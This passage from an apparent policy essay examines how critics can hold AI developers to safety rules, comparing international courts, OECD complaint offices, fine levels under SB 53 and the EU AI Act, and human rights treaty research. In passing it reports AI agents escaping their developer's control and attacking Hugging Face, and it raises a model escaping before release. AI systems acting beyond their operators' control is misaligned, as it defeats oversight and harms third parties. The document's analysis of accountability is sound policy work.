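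Where all three are low, governments control the whole process. A citizen must persuade a government to take up a grievance, and that government will weigh the claim against everything else it wants from the other side. Under GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), Mexico won a ruling against an American law that protected dolphins from tuna fishing. The United States induced Mexico to drop the case before anyone could enforce the ruling. In 1986, Nicaragua won a case at the International Court of Justice over the American mining of its harbours. The United States refused to comply, and in 1990 it asked a new Nicaraguan government to abandon the claim, reportedly as a condition of future aid.

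In the EU, by contrast, a company can challenge a state's rules without a government first deciding that the case is worth a diplomatic dispute. In the *Cassis de Dijon* case of 1979, a German importer sued the German authorities over rules that kept out a French liqueur. A German court referred the legal question to the EU's Court of Justice and then applied the answer, so the German government could not have ignored it without defying its own judges.

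Keohane and colleagues expected easier access to international courts to lead to more cases, and to more cases against the complainant's own government. Average caseloads since each court's founding roughly fit the first expectation. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, where both states must agree to appear, averaged 0.3 cases a year, the International Court of Justice 1.7, and the EU's court about 100.

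The WTO does not fit so well. Only governments can sue there, yet it averaged 30.5 cases a year. The European Court of Human Rights, where most cases came from individuals, averaged 23.9 before its reforms of the late 1990s. The WTO's higher figure is probably due to the industries with money at stake in trade disputes. American firms lobby their government to bring a case, help to prepare it and wait outside during the hearing. AI safety has no such industry. A loss of control over an advanced model would hurt nearly everyone, and those people would be scattered and unorganised, as Keohane and colleagues noted of the people affected by cases at the International Court of Justice.

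More cases can also make the law stronger. A court that hears cases regularly can interpret vague rules, and the people who win become a group that wants governments to obey. In 1963 the Court of Justice used a Dutch transport company's dispute over import duties to declare that the EU's founding treaty gave individuals rights in their national courts. The treaty did not say so explicitly, and governments could not easily reverse the ruling because amending the treaty required unanimous agreement.

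The article was exploratory, and its figures cannot show that access caused the difference. Governments that already trust one another may be more willing both to open a court to private people and to obey it. The law professors Eric Posner and John Yoo argued in 2005 that international tribunals generally work best when states keep them dependent, and that Europe's courts are a special case because Europe is politically integrated. Helfer and Slaughter (2005), in *Why States Create International Tribunals*, replied that states make courts independent to make their own promises credible, while keeping formal and political means of control. Both sides would accept that a government can leave a court's jurisdiction, as the United States did when it withdrew from the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction during the Nicaragua dispute.

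### Help from abroad

Critics who cannot get a hearing in their own country's courts can seek allies abroad. The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink called this the boomerang pattern in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998). When a government ignores domestic groups, they pass evidence to foreign organisations, which persuade their own governments or an international body to put pressure on the first government.

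Under Argentina's military junta of 1976 to 1983, relatives of people the security forces had abducted got no answers from the courts. They and exiled activists took the evidence to Amnesty International and to politicians in Washington. The United States cut military aid, and the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights visited in 1979 to investigate.

Keck and Sikkink thought such campaigns worked best against a target that wanted something from outsiders, such as aid, trade or a good reputation. It also helped if the target had made a public promise, because campaigners could then show that its conduct fell short. Campaigns were most effective when they concerned bodily harm to vulnerable people and when few steps linked the harm to whoever caused it. AI developers have made many promises and want access to foreign markets. But many steps separate a skipped safety test from an injury,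 and there may be no injury yet.

The pattern applies less widely than in the 1990s because many groups in poorer countries now have their own contacts in government and at international institutions, and no longer need a Western organisation to speak for them. For AI safety, the usual geography is also reversed, since the leading Western developers are American and a critic in San Francisco may find EU institutions more receptive than the US government.

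### Five places to complain

| | Who may complain | Against whom | What can result | Caseload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | Victims of a breach and some associations, after trying the national courts | 46 European states | A binding judgment, whose execution other governments supervise | About 36,800 applications decided in 2024, some 26,000 of them without a judgment |
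| Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee | Any member of the public | Member states and the EU | Findings and recommendations; the members can suspend a state's privileges | About 200 complaints from the public since 2004 |
| Commission for Environmental Cooperation | People and organisations in North America | The United States, Canada and Mexico | A factual record without a verdict | More than 100 submissions since 1995, and fewer than 30 records |
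| World Bank Inspection Panel | Two or more people whom a Bank project has harmed or may harm | The World Bank | A report to the Bank's board and a plan of action from its management | More than 160 requests since 1994, about a quarter of them fully investigated |
| OECD National Contact Points | Any interested person or organisation | Multinational companies | Mediation or a public statement, neither of them enforceable | 120 complaints in 2025 |

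The European Court of Human Rights has the most power of the five, and it recently ruled on a danger that threatens everyone. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), four elderly women and an association of more than 2,000 older women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. The court turned away the four women because none was affected intensely enough to count as a victim. But it accepted the association's complaint and found that Switzerland had breached the right to private and family life.

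To bring a climate case under this ruling, an association must be lawfully established or entitled to act in the country concerned, exist to defend people there against climate change, and be qualified to represent those affected. It does not have to show that any member would have standing individually. The judges wanted to keep out lawsuits from the general public, but recognised that individuals could hardly ever bring such a case. Allowing associations to sue avoids the problem that defeated Hunt in Hawaii and Greenpeace in Luxembourg.

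An AI safety group could argue that a loss of control over AI raises the same difficulty. However, the court tied its reasoning closely to climate change, where it could rely on decades of scientific assessments and international agreements. The group would also have to go through a European country's own courts first, and could then sue only that country's government for failing to protect people, not the developer. Even if the group won a binding judgment, the government might not comply. Both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared in June 2024 that the country was already doing enough, and the committee of governments that supervises judgments kept the case open the following year.

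The Aarhus Convention is a treaty on the public's rights to environmental information, participation and access to justice. Anyone can complain to its Compliance Committee, whose members are independent experts. In 2008 the environmental group ClientEarth complained about the strict test of individual concern that keeps public interest groups out of the EU's courts. The committee found in 2017 that the EU was breaking the convention. The EU at first declined to endorse the finding, becoming the first party to do so, but in 2021 it changed its law to let environmental groups challenge many more decisions. The committee could not impose fines, but its finding helped critics get into court. The change covers only environmental law, so it does not help a group that wants to challenge the AI Office.

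Citizen submissions in North America began under an agreement that accompanied the 1994 free trade deal and continue under its successor. A resident can assert that the United States, Canada or Mexico is failing to enforce its own environmental law. The commission's staff can recommend an investigation, but it goes ahead only if two of the three governments vote for it, and the accused government has a vote. The staff then publish a factual record. In one from 2020, they reported valid scientific evidence that contaminated water was seeping into groundwater from the waste ponds of Alberta's oil sands, but they did not say whether Canada had failed to enforce its law. Critics can use such a record elsewhere, but they have to make their own case that the government failed to enforce its law.

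Villagers can complain to the World Bank's Inspection Panel that the Bank broke its own rules on matters such as resettlement and environmental damage. The panel's first case, in 1994, concerned the planned Arun III dam in Nepal. The Bank withdrew from the project the next year, and Nepal could not build the dam as planned without the Bank's money. The panel can therefore affect a project through its lender without any power over the government or the builder. Frontier AI developers also need enormous amounts of outside money, but their investors have not agreed to a set of safety rules or created a panel to hear complaints about violations.

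### Complaints to the OECD's contact points

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, has the only one of these procedures that takes complaints against companies. Its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, first adopted in 1976, are recommendations from governments that companies have no legal duty to follow. They cover human rights, labour, the environment, disclosure and other matters. A central recommendation is due diligence, meaning that a company should look for harm its business might do, prevent or reduce it, and account for how it does so. The 52 participating governments must each maintain a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the Guidelines and has accepted complaints since 2000.

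A contact point first decides whether a complaint deserves further examination. If so, it offers to mediate. If mediation fails or the company refuses to take part, the contact point closes the case with a public statement, which may contain recommendations. Some contact points also state whether the company observed the Guidelines. A year or so later, the contact point may check what the company has done.

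Complainants do not need to have been harmed themselves. For example, two members of the French parliament brought a case against the fashion retailer Shein. According to the Accountability Toolkit's *NCP Complaint Pathfinder*, a guide for complainants, complainants cannot file anonymously but can ask the office to keep their identity confidential. An outside critic of an AI company would therefore find it easier to bring a complaint here than under any procedure described so far, except the Aarhus committee's.

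The results of this procedure have often disappointed people. Daniel, Wilde-Ramsing and colleagues (2015) wrote *Remedy Remains Rare* for OECD Watch, a network of more than 100 civil society organisations. They examined 250 complaints that communities, individuals and NGOs had filed since 2001 and counted four kinds of benefit.

| Benefit | Complaints, out of 250 |
|---|---|
| The company or contact point acknowledged wrongdoing | 20 |
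| The company improved a policy or its due diligence | 20 |
| Conditions improved directly for the victims | 3 |
| The victims received compensation | 0 |

Only 35 complaints (14%) brought any benefit, and some of those brought more than one. In 11 of the 20 cases with an acknowledgement of wrongdoing, that was the only benefit. The offices rejected 43% of all complaints, and 52% of those filed since the start of 2012, after governments had updated the Guidelines. The share that brought a benefit fell from almost 17% of complaints filed before 2012 to 10% of those filed later, although part of that drop may be because newer cases had had less time to succeed.

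OECD Watch campaigns for binding rules and judges the procedure by what it does for people whom a company has already harmed. By that standard, three successes in 250 cases is a very poor record. A critic who wants an AI developer to run a missing safety test is instead asking for a change in company policy, which complainants got in 8% of cases. For example, the oil company SOCO promised not to explore further in Virunga National Park in the Democratic Republic of the Congo unless UNESCO and the government agreed that this was compatible with the park's World Heritage status. Formula One made its first public commitment to respect human rights after a complaint about its races in Bahrain.

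Three of the obstacles that Daniel and colleagues describe would matter a great deal for AI safety. One is how complaint bodies treat harm that has not happened yet. Campaigners told the British contact point that a planned coal mine at Phulbari in Bangladesh would displace up to 130,000 people. The contact point rejected the main allegations about future effects because it accepted the company's assurance that it would address those effects. A developer accused of neglecting catastrophic risk could offer a similar assurance, and would probably have published it already.

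Another obstacle is proof. Contact points are supposed to ask whether a complaint is "material and substantiated", but their procedural rules at the time did not define "substantiated", and offices interpreted it very differently. Mexican landowners submitted independent tests showing too much arsenic in a mine's waste water, and the Mexican office dismissed them as neither conclusive nor official. In 2013, campaigners complained to the British office about Gamma and to the German office about Trovicor, alleging that both companies had sold surveillance technology to Bahrain's government. Both companies refused to say whether their products were in use there. The British office accepted the case against Gamma on circumstantial evidence, such as the similarity between the company's advertised software and malware sent to Bahraini activists. The German office would examine only Trovicor's general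 policies.

The British office never established that Gamma had supplied Bahrain, but it found that the company had broken the Guidelines by not taking steps to identify and prevent possible harm from its products. That reasoning is useful to critics of AI developers, who can rarely prove what a model did inside a company but can more easily show that the company has published no evidence that it looked for a danger.

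The third obstacle is cost, and sometimes retaliation. Some offices make complainants pay for translation and travel. An Indian supplier responded to a complaint about the clothing company G-Star by bringing a criminal defamation case against the Dutch NGOs behind it. The defamation case drew attention to the dispute, and a former Dutch prime minister stepped in to mediate, but a group with less money might have given up.

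### The figures since 2015

Complainants now occasionally receive compensation. OECD Watch's *The State of Remedy under the OECD Guidelines* (2018) found that five of the 18 NGO and community cases that ended in 2017 led to some element of remedy. In one of them, former employees of the brewer Heineken received compensation. Results vary from year to year. Only two cases brought by NGOs led to remedy in 2018, according to OECD Watch's *Report finds only two OECD Natl. Contact Point cases brought by NGOs* (2019). In 2024 the contact points facilitated three agreements in civil society cases. OECD Watch's *Analysing community and NGO-led complaints concluded in 2024* attributes the good results to a small minority of contact points and notes that most contact points lack their own budget.

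The contact points received 120 complaints of all kinds in 2025, more than double the previous record of 58, according to the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026). Individuals filed 71% of them. Among the cases that ended that year, the contact points accepted 39% of those from individuals and 86% of those from NGOs, though there were only 14 NGO cases. An experienced watchdog therefore has a much better chance of a hearing than the figures from 2015 suggest.

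The offices closed 56 cases in 2025, 30 of which they had accepted. Seven ended in agreement, and in seven others the office declared that the company had not observed the Guidelines. Companies have become somewhat more willing to take part. Their refusal was the reason for 39% of the cases that ended without agreement, down from 64% two years earlier. But the average case took 29 months, about twice as long as it should. At the pace of OpenAI's recent releases, the company might replace a model several times before an office issued a statement on it.

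The offices also do not always find out whether a statement has had any effect. They reported following up on recommendations in six cases in 2025. The companies had carried out all the recommendations in two cases and none in another two, and the office drew no conclusion in the remaining two. Pressure sometimes takes years to work. The British office ruled in 2022 that Bonsucro, which certifies sugar producers, had failed to look properly into alleged abuses in Cambodia by one of its members. The complainants and Bonsucro resumed talks only in January 2025, after the office contacted them again, and then reached an agreement.

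### Technology companies before the contact points

Only 13 complaints in 2025 concerned the information and communication sector, which in the OECD's classification includes social media and AI companies, though this was almost twice the sector's usual share. In December 2025, the Norwegian contact point found that the telecommunications company Telenor had not examined the human rights risks well enough when it sold its business in Myanmar. In May 2025, the Dutch contact point decided a case closer to AI, which drivers' representatives had filed against Uber four years earlier. It found, among other failings, that Uber's way of blocking drivers lacked transparency and a proper means of appeal, and it pointed to the risks of letting algorithms decide.

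In the best-known complaint against a technology company, 16 Rohingya refugees asked the Irish contact point in December 2021 to examine Facebook's part in the violence that drove 750,000 people out of Myanmar in 2017. They wanted the company, now called Meta, to pay for schools in the refugee camp in Bangladesh where many of them live. According to OECD Watch, the Irish office passed the complaint to its American counterpart in June 2022. OECD Watch lists no outcome, and the OECD's official entry for the case, *An NGO & a social media company*, still described it as in progress in late 2024.

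Survivors have meanwhile sought other remedies. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Justice Initiative Supports Rohingya Survivor in SEC Complaint Against Meta* (2025) describes a complaint to the American securities regulator that Meta misled its shareholders about its role. This is the boomerang pattern again. People with no influence over Meta appealed to an authority that protects investors, presenting a human rights grievance as a disclosure violation.

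Nobody appears to have filed a complaint against OpenAI or xAI with a contact point. Critics have had a better opportunity to do so since 19 February 2026, when the OECD published guidance on how companies should apply the Guidelines to AI (Petterson, *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*). OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* says the guidance fails to identify the many risks AI poses to people and the environment, but calls it a useful resource. A critic could cite the guidance to argue that a developer had not searched adequately for dangers, without proving that a model had hurt anyone.

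Which country's office handles a complaint may matter more than the complaint's content. When a company has its headquarters in one participating country and the problem arises in another, the office in the headquarters country usually takes the lead. For OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, that would be the American office, which has traditionally not ruled on whether a company broke the Guidelines. A critic might therefore prefer to complain in Europe about the company's conduct there. The French office did find against Shein, whose headquarters are outside the participating countries.

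### AI companies compared with states

Most of what scholars know about outside pressure on powerful rule-breakers comes from campaigns against governments. Because AI companies differ from governments, such pressure works better on them in some respects and worse in others than those campaigns suggest.

A state is generally bound only by the treaties it joins, and it can usually leave them. Belarus left the Aarhus Convention in 2022, after the other members had suspended some of its rights for closing down an environmental group. An AI developer cannot opt out of SB 53, or of the AI Act if it wants European customers, though it can lobby against a statute and write itself an undemanding framework. This makes codified standards a firmer basis for criticism than most treaties. Voluntary commitments and the OECD's Guidelines lack that advantage, because a company can ignore them or decline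 to take part in a complaint process.

Rulings against companies in domestic courts are also much easier to enforce than international rulings against governments. An international court that rules against a government normally has to wait for that government to act. A California judge who rules against OpenAI can fine it or order it to change its conduct, and the state can enforce the order. Keohane and colleagues found that international bodies more often give private people access than give their rulings direct force in national courts. The new AI statutes have the opposite problem, because rulings under them would be easy to enforce but critics can hardly ever ask for one. Opening an existing court to critics is a smaller task than building an enforcement system from nothing, the task human rights campaigners faced.

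A developer can avoid a state's rules by training a model elsewhere or keeping a product out of that market, whereas Switzerland cannot relocate to avoid the European Court of Human Rights. Meta said in 2024 that it would withhold some of its new models from the EU because the rules were unpredictable. But large data centres take years to build, and a law covering everyone who sells in a market applies wherever their computers are. Moving therefore weakens legal control over training and internal use more than over sales. This is a problem for critics worried about loss of control, because a model could escape from its developer before it is sold.

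Companies depend on customers abroad, which gives foreign governments leverage over them that few governments have over another state. In January 2026 people used xAI's Grok chatbot to make sexualised fake images of real people. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, while the UK and the EU moved more gradually (Figueiredo, Santiago and Brandstätter, 2026, *X's Grok deepfake controversy exposes fragmented global online safety enforcement*). According to Tech Policy Press' *Regulators are going after Grok and X*, Indonesia demanded formal registration and changes to content moderation before it would restore access, and X, the social network that carries Grok, promised improvements. Brazil gave xAI 30 days to stop the images.

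The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada had less leverage. X and xAI rejected its preliminary conclusions. It acknowledged that the companies had added safeguards but could not declare the complaint resolved, because they had not shown that the safeguards worked. The companies seem to have responded faster to the threat of losing a market than to a regulator's finding, although the countries differed in too many ways to be sure. The case also suited campaigners unusually well because the victims were identifiable, the images were publicly visible, and nobody needed to explain how the chatbot had caused the harm.

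Investors are a less certain source of pressure. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *Investor pressure on Palantir builds* describes efforts to get shareholders to abandon the data analysis company over its military and immigration work. Activists in Minneapolis are asking the Swiss National Bank to sell a stake of about $1.1 billion, but this is a tiny part of Palantir, and the company's government customers want the services the activists object to. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* compares how Microsoft, Anthropic and Palantir responded differently to similar warnings. Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit in September 2025, within weeks of press reports that the unit was using them for mass surveillance. Customers and investors can make a company more responsive than a government is, but only if they care about the rule in question,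 and most people who pay for a chatbot have never heard of a safety framework.

Secrecy puts critics of AI companies at a disadvantage. Governments also hide their abuses, but torture and censorship leave witnesses, and some human rights commissions can visit a country to interview them. When a company skips a safety test, there are no witnesses outside the company, and it can withhold its records by calling them trade secrets or saying that publishing them would help attackers. Secrecy hinders regulators less than critics, as California's inquiry into OpenAI showed. The best substitute for inside knowledge that critics have found so far is to complain about missing procedures, as in the complaint against Gamma.

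Perhaps a dozen companies train the most capable AI models, while human rights groups in Europe have 46 governments to watch. Even a nonprofit as small as The Midas Project can read every framework and system card these companies publish, and when one company makes a concession, critics can demand the same from the rest. But so few companies will produce few cases, so courts and regulators will be slow to build up the body of decisions that made the EU's law strong.

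The companies also have little reason to police one another. Governments obey trade rulings partly because an injured trading partner can retaliate, and exporters who fear retaliation press their own government to comply. By contrast, a developer that reported a rival's missing safety test would gain little and invite scrutiny of its own practices.

The small number of companies also makes each one important to its home government. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. A European regulator that acts on a critic's complaint may therefore have to deal with the US government as well as the developer, much as Nicaragua did after winning its case.

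## Whether weakly enforced rules change conduct

A company that cared only about money would break a safety rule whenever it stood to gain more than the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The economist Gary Becker made this the standard way to think about deterrence in 1968. Real companies also worry about their reputation and staff, but this calculation shows how much fines alone can deter violations.

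### What a violation costs

SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer it can fine, and a much smaller share for the largest. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly nearing $20 billion a year in early 2026, according to Gallagher, and a company of that size takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

*Article 101* of the EU AI Act caps these fines at €15 million or 3% of the provider's turnover, whichever is higher, so the cap rises with company size once turnover exceeds €500 million. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the cap is $600 million.

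Suppose such a company could gain $20 million by releasing a model a few weeks early, before finishing a required test, and had a 10% chance of facing a penalty. Both numbers are invented.

| | Maximum penalty | Expected penalty at a 10% chance | Chance needed to cancel out a $20 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $100,000 | Not even certainty is enough |
| New York and Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | $300,000 | Not even certainty is enough |
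| SB 53 before the legislature cut the cap | $10 million | $1 million | Not even certainty is enough |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | $60 million | About 3% |

The American results depend on treating the early release as one violation. If a California court counted 200 violations, the expected penalty would match the gain. The EU result depends on the Commission imposing the maximum fine, which it may well not do. It has to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, hear the provider's side, and consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The Court of Justice can then raise, lower or cancel the fine. If the Commission imposed a tenth of the maximum, the expected penalty would be $6 million, and the early release would be profitable.

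Outside critics can raise the chance of a penalty but not the maximum penalty. In this example, if a California watchdog's evidence made a penalty certain, the company's expected cost would rise by $900,000, far too little to change its decision. In the EU, each percentage point added to the chance of a penalty could raise the expected cost by as much as $6 million. Critics' evidence could therefore have the most effect in the EU, where they have no formal way to submit it.

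In the text of SB 53 that AGORA archived, the penalty clause applies only to large developers. Developers below the revenue threshold must still publish a basic transparency report for each new frontier model and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but they face no fine if they don't.

Other laws can make a violation much more expensive. California is seeking the $2,500 penalty from each defendant in its suit against OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 losses of control as one violation by both named defendants, the penalties would total about $400,000. Prosecutors often count many more violations, such as one for each misled customer. A fixed fine can still be smaller than the profit from breaking a rule, but the state is also seeking an order to hand over the profit, which would remove the financial gain.

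The chance of a penalty also depends on what a regulator can find out. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and a few dozen redacted messages. The state can ask a judge to enforce a subpoena. In the EU, the Commission can fine a provider for withholding documents or supplying misleading ones.

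### The dispute over weak sanctions

Scholars of international law have long argued over how much governments' compliance depends on weighing the penalties for breaking a rule against the gains. Most treaties have weak sanctions or none, yet governments keep most of their treaty promises most of the time.

*The New Sovereignty* (1995), by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, argues that sanctions have little to do with why governments comply with treaties. Governments negotiate rules they can accept and need each other's goodwill in future, and their officials follow the rules as a matter of routine. When governments do break a treaty, the usual causes are vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time it takes to change a country's practices. Chayes and Chayes therefore preferred to manage compliance through reporting, review, technical help and persuasion. Sanctions are expensive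 to impose, and governments rarely use them against powerful states.

Some of the AI disputes fit this account. OpenAI blamed ambiguous wording for the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex. It also says it didn't know it had lost control of the agents attacking Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it, days later. A fine cannot make a company stop something it has not noticed, although it might persuade the company to improve its monitoring. The AI Office's preference for private talks with developers is close to what Chayes and Chayes recommended.

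In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that compliance with treaties was high, but suspected that this was because many treaties required so little. They called an agreement deep if it made governments behave very differently than they would have without it. A shallow agreement needs no sanctions because no government is tempted to break it. As agreements get deeper, governments gain more by cheating, so preventing it takes stronger punishments.

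If a city requires every café to own a fridge, almost all of them will comply. This doesn't show that cafés would also obey a rule to throw away all unsold food every night if there were no inspectors.

SB 53 looks shallow by this definition, since it mostly codifies existing practice. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025), Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that the companies the act covers were "basically already doing these things". According to the California Legislature's analysis, the amendments that lowered the act's penalty cap also dropped the requirement that companies publicly disclose their assessments of risk from internal use.

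High compliance with SB 53 would therefore be weak evidence that a $1 million fine is enough. Publishing a framework is a very small burden for a large developer. A better test is whether developers meet their duty to follow the framework when doing so would delay a valuable release. The Midas Project's allegations are mostly about that duty.

A shallow rule can also become deeper without anyone amending it. In 2023, a promise to stop development at a certain level of danger required no change in conduct, because no model was close to that level. Once models approached it, keeping the promise meant stopping while rivals continued. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases making them depend on what competitors do. Downs and his co-authors would expect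 this of a demanding promise with no sanction for breaking it. SB 53 does not prevent it, because a developer can lawfully rewrite a promise it no longer wants to keep.

### What human rights treaties changed

Researchers have studied human rights treaties more thoroughly than almost any other weakly enforced rules. Governments and companies respond to different pressures, but these studies test whether a formal promise changes the conduct of a party that is hard to punish.

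Oona Hathaway published the first large study, *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, in 2002. It covered genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and the political representation of women in 166 countries over nearly 40 years. Countries that had ratified treaties generally had better records than those that had not. But once she accounted for other differences, such as wealth and democracy, she found that ratification was not reliably associated with better practice for any treaty, and was associated with worse practice for several.

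Her explanation was that a government gets immediate credit for ratifying a treaty, while hardly anyone checks what it does next. Ratification can therefore relieve the pressure for real change. Fully democratic countries were a partial exception, since ratification there was sometimes associated with better practice.

In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World: The Paradox of Empty Promises* (2005), Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui studied political killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment in about 150 countries from 1976 to 1999. They reported that governments which ratified more of the main UN treaties were no less repressive, and sometimes more so, but that countries whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations had less repression. They concluded that even an insincere promise helps to make human rights a standard that everybody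 recognises, which activists can then use against governments that never meant to comply.

This finding is encouraging for outside critics, but the memberships may be partly a result of better conduct, because a government that represses its people less will let more of them join international organisations.

Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) tested the effects of public criticism on governments in 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She used reports by Amnesty International, Western news coverage and condemnations by the UN's human rights commission. Governments that were criticised often improved political rights afterwards, such as by holding elections. They rarely reduced killings and torture, and some increased them. Some governments did not control their police well enough to stop the abuse. Others seemed to use violence to offset their concessions, for example by terrorising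 opponents before an election they had agreed to hold.

An AI developer under criticism can make a similar choice. It can publish a missing model card in a few days, as Google eventually did, without fixing a more expensive problem inside the company. Nobody has shown that developers do this systematically, but a critic who gets a document should not assume that anything else has changed.

Beth Simmons's *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), the most optimistic of these studies, combines statistics with accounts of particular countries. Simmons argued that treaties work mainly through domestic politics. Ratification puts an issue on the government's agenda, gives people a legal text to use in court, and makes it easier for them to organise. The effects were largest in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships, because people there had both a reason to use the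 treaty and some freedom to do so. People in stable democracies usually had good protection already, and people in stable dictatorships could not safely demand it.

Japan, one of her cases, was a democracy but had very unequal workplaces. In 1985 it passed an equal employment law so that it could ratify the UN convention on discrimination against women. The law only asked employers to make an effort to treat women equally in hiring and promotion, and carried no penalties. Women's groups kept citing the convention in lawsuits and before the UN committee that monitors it, and in 1997 parliament banned discrimination against women in hiring and promotion.

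SB 53 has put frontier safety on the agenda and given critics a text to cite. It helps them much less in court, and Simmons thought litigation was an important part of how treaties worked. The American cases closest to the litigation she described are suits under older consumer and nuisance laws.

### Who signs and who keeps score

These studies disagree partly because governments choose which treaties to ratify. A treaty will appear to have worked if governments ratify it because they have already decided to stop torturing prisoners, and to have done harm if abusive governments ratify it to deflect criticism. James Vreeland found in 2008 that dictatorships with several political parties tended to torture more and to join the UN Convention against Torture more often than other dictatorships. A researcher who simply compared dictatorships that joined with those that didn't would blame the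 convention for torture that had more to do with the kind of government that joined.

Researchers have tried to correct for this selection bias. Simmons used factors that affect whether a country ratifies but should not directly affect its practices, such as how many of its neighbours have ratified. In 2010 Daniel Hill compared countries that had been similar before one of them ratified. He still found worse practices after ratification of the torture convention, but better practices after ratification of the convention on discrimination against women. Neither method can fully account for intentions that a government never reveals.

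In *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014), Christopher Fariss identified a different problem. Most of the data come from scholars who read the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department and score each country. Over the decades, the reports' writers have acquired more sources, looked in more places, and counted more kinds of treatment as abuse. As a result, a country whose police behaved the same would slowly get a worse score, and one that improved might appear unchanged.

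Fariss built a statistical model that allowed the standard in these reports to become stricter over time. As a baseline, he used records of genocides and other mass killings, which he assumed researchers had judged more consistently. In his results, respect for people's physical safety had improved since about 1980 and was higher in countries that had ratified the torture convention.

David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov objected in 2018 that the data on mass killings accounted for the result. They replaced the data on torture and lesser abuses with random numbers, reran the model and got the same improvement. When they relaxed Fariss's assumptions so that all kinds of abuse could count equally, the improvement disappeared.

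Researchers still dispute the average effect of ratifying a treaty and the direction of the overall trend. They agree more about the conditions in which treaties help. Hathaway, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, and Simmons all found better results where people outside the government could organise and press it to keep its word. This work offers little evidence that ratification helps where nobody can use the treaty in this way.

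Companies chose whether to sign the White House and Seoul commitments, but SB 53 applies to every large developer. Differences in who signed up therefore cannot explain the act's results, but critics and supporters also have no similar group of large developers outside the act to use for comparison. They can only compare the same companies before and after January 2026, in a year when the models, the competition and the politics of AI all changed.

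### Scores for the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point only if its own published documents showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers independently scored each company, using evidence up to the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team then settled the rest.

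| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon and Meta | 66.7% each |
| Nine other companies | Between 36.7% and 53.3% |
| Apple, which signed a year after the first group | 13.3% |

The average score was 53%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. The paper's main text gives that average as 22.9%, which is impossible with 11 zeros and no score above 66.7%. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34%). Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared safety information with the government.

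The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated images and audio so that people can recognise them. Half the companies made no models that generate images or audio, so they got the points automatically. Every company reported what its models could do, which it had a commercial reason to do anyway.

These scores measure disclosure, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its word. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish information. A company might guard its weights well and say nothing about it, since a detailed description could help a thief. A company might also earn a point without fully keeping a commitment. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

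The scores also do not show that the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. The first group had slightly longer to act, but Wang and colleagues suspect its members' business practices were closer to the commitments from the start. Hathaway faced the same selection problem with treaties.

SB 53 will make disclosure scores even harder to interpret. It requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased model weights, so anyone who repeated the scoring today should find higher scores for weight security, even if no company had improved its security.

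Stricter scoring can make conduct appear to worsen when it has not, as Fariss argued about human rights. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) grades 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure. Scores improved at first and then declined. But the 2025 edition made several indicators more demanding and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, which may explain part of the decline.

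The Future of Life Institute tries to judge safety more broadly. In its summer 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. No company got more than a C+, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, and none got more than a C- for its plans to prevent an existential disaster. The grades are expert opinions, not inspection results. One of the experts, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which helped write SB 53. The institute found that developers had published fuller frameworks as the American and EU deadlines approached, but that some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear decision-maker.

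### Conduct since the rules became binding

The closest thing to a before-and-after test of SB 53 is *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which examines the wording of safety frameworks. Zhu collected every public version from 12 developers and traced individual commitments through 12 revisions. Of the existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to a less binding document. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold partly by whether AI was doubling the pace of research compared with 2020 to 2024, but later removed both the doubling criterion and the comparison dates.

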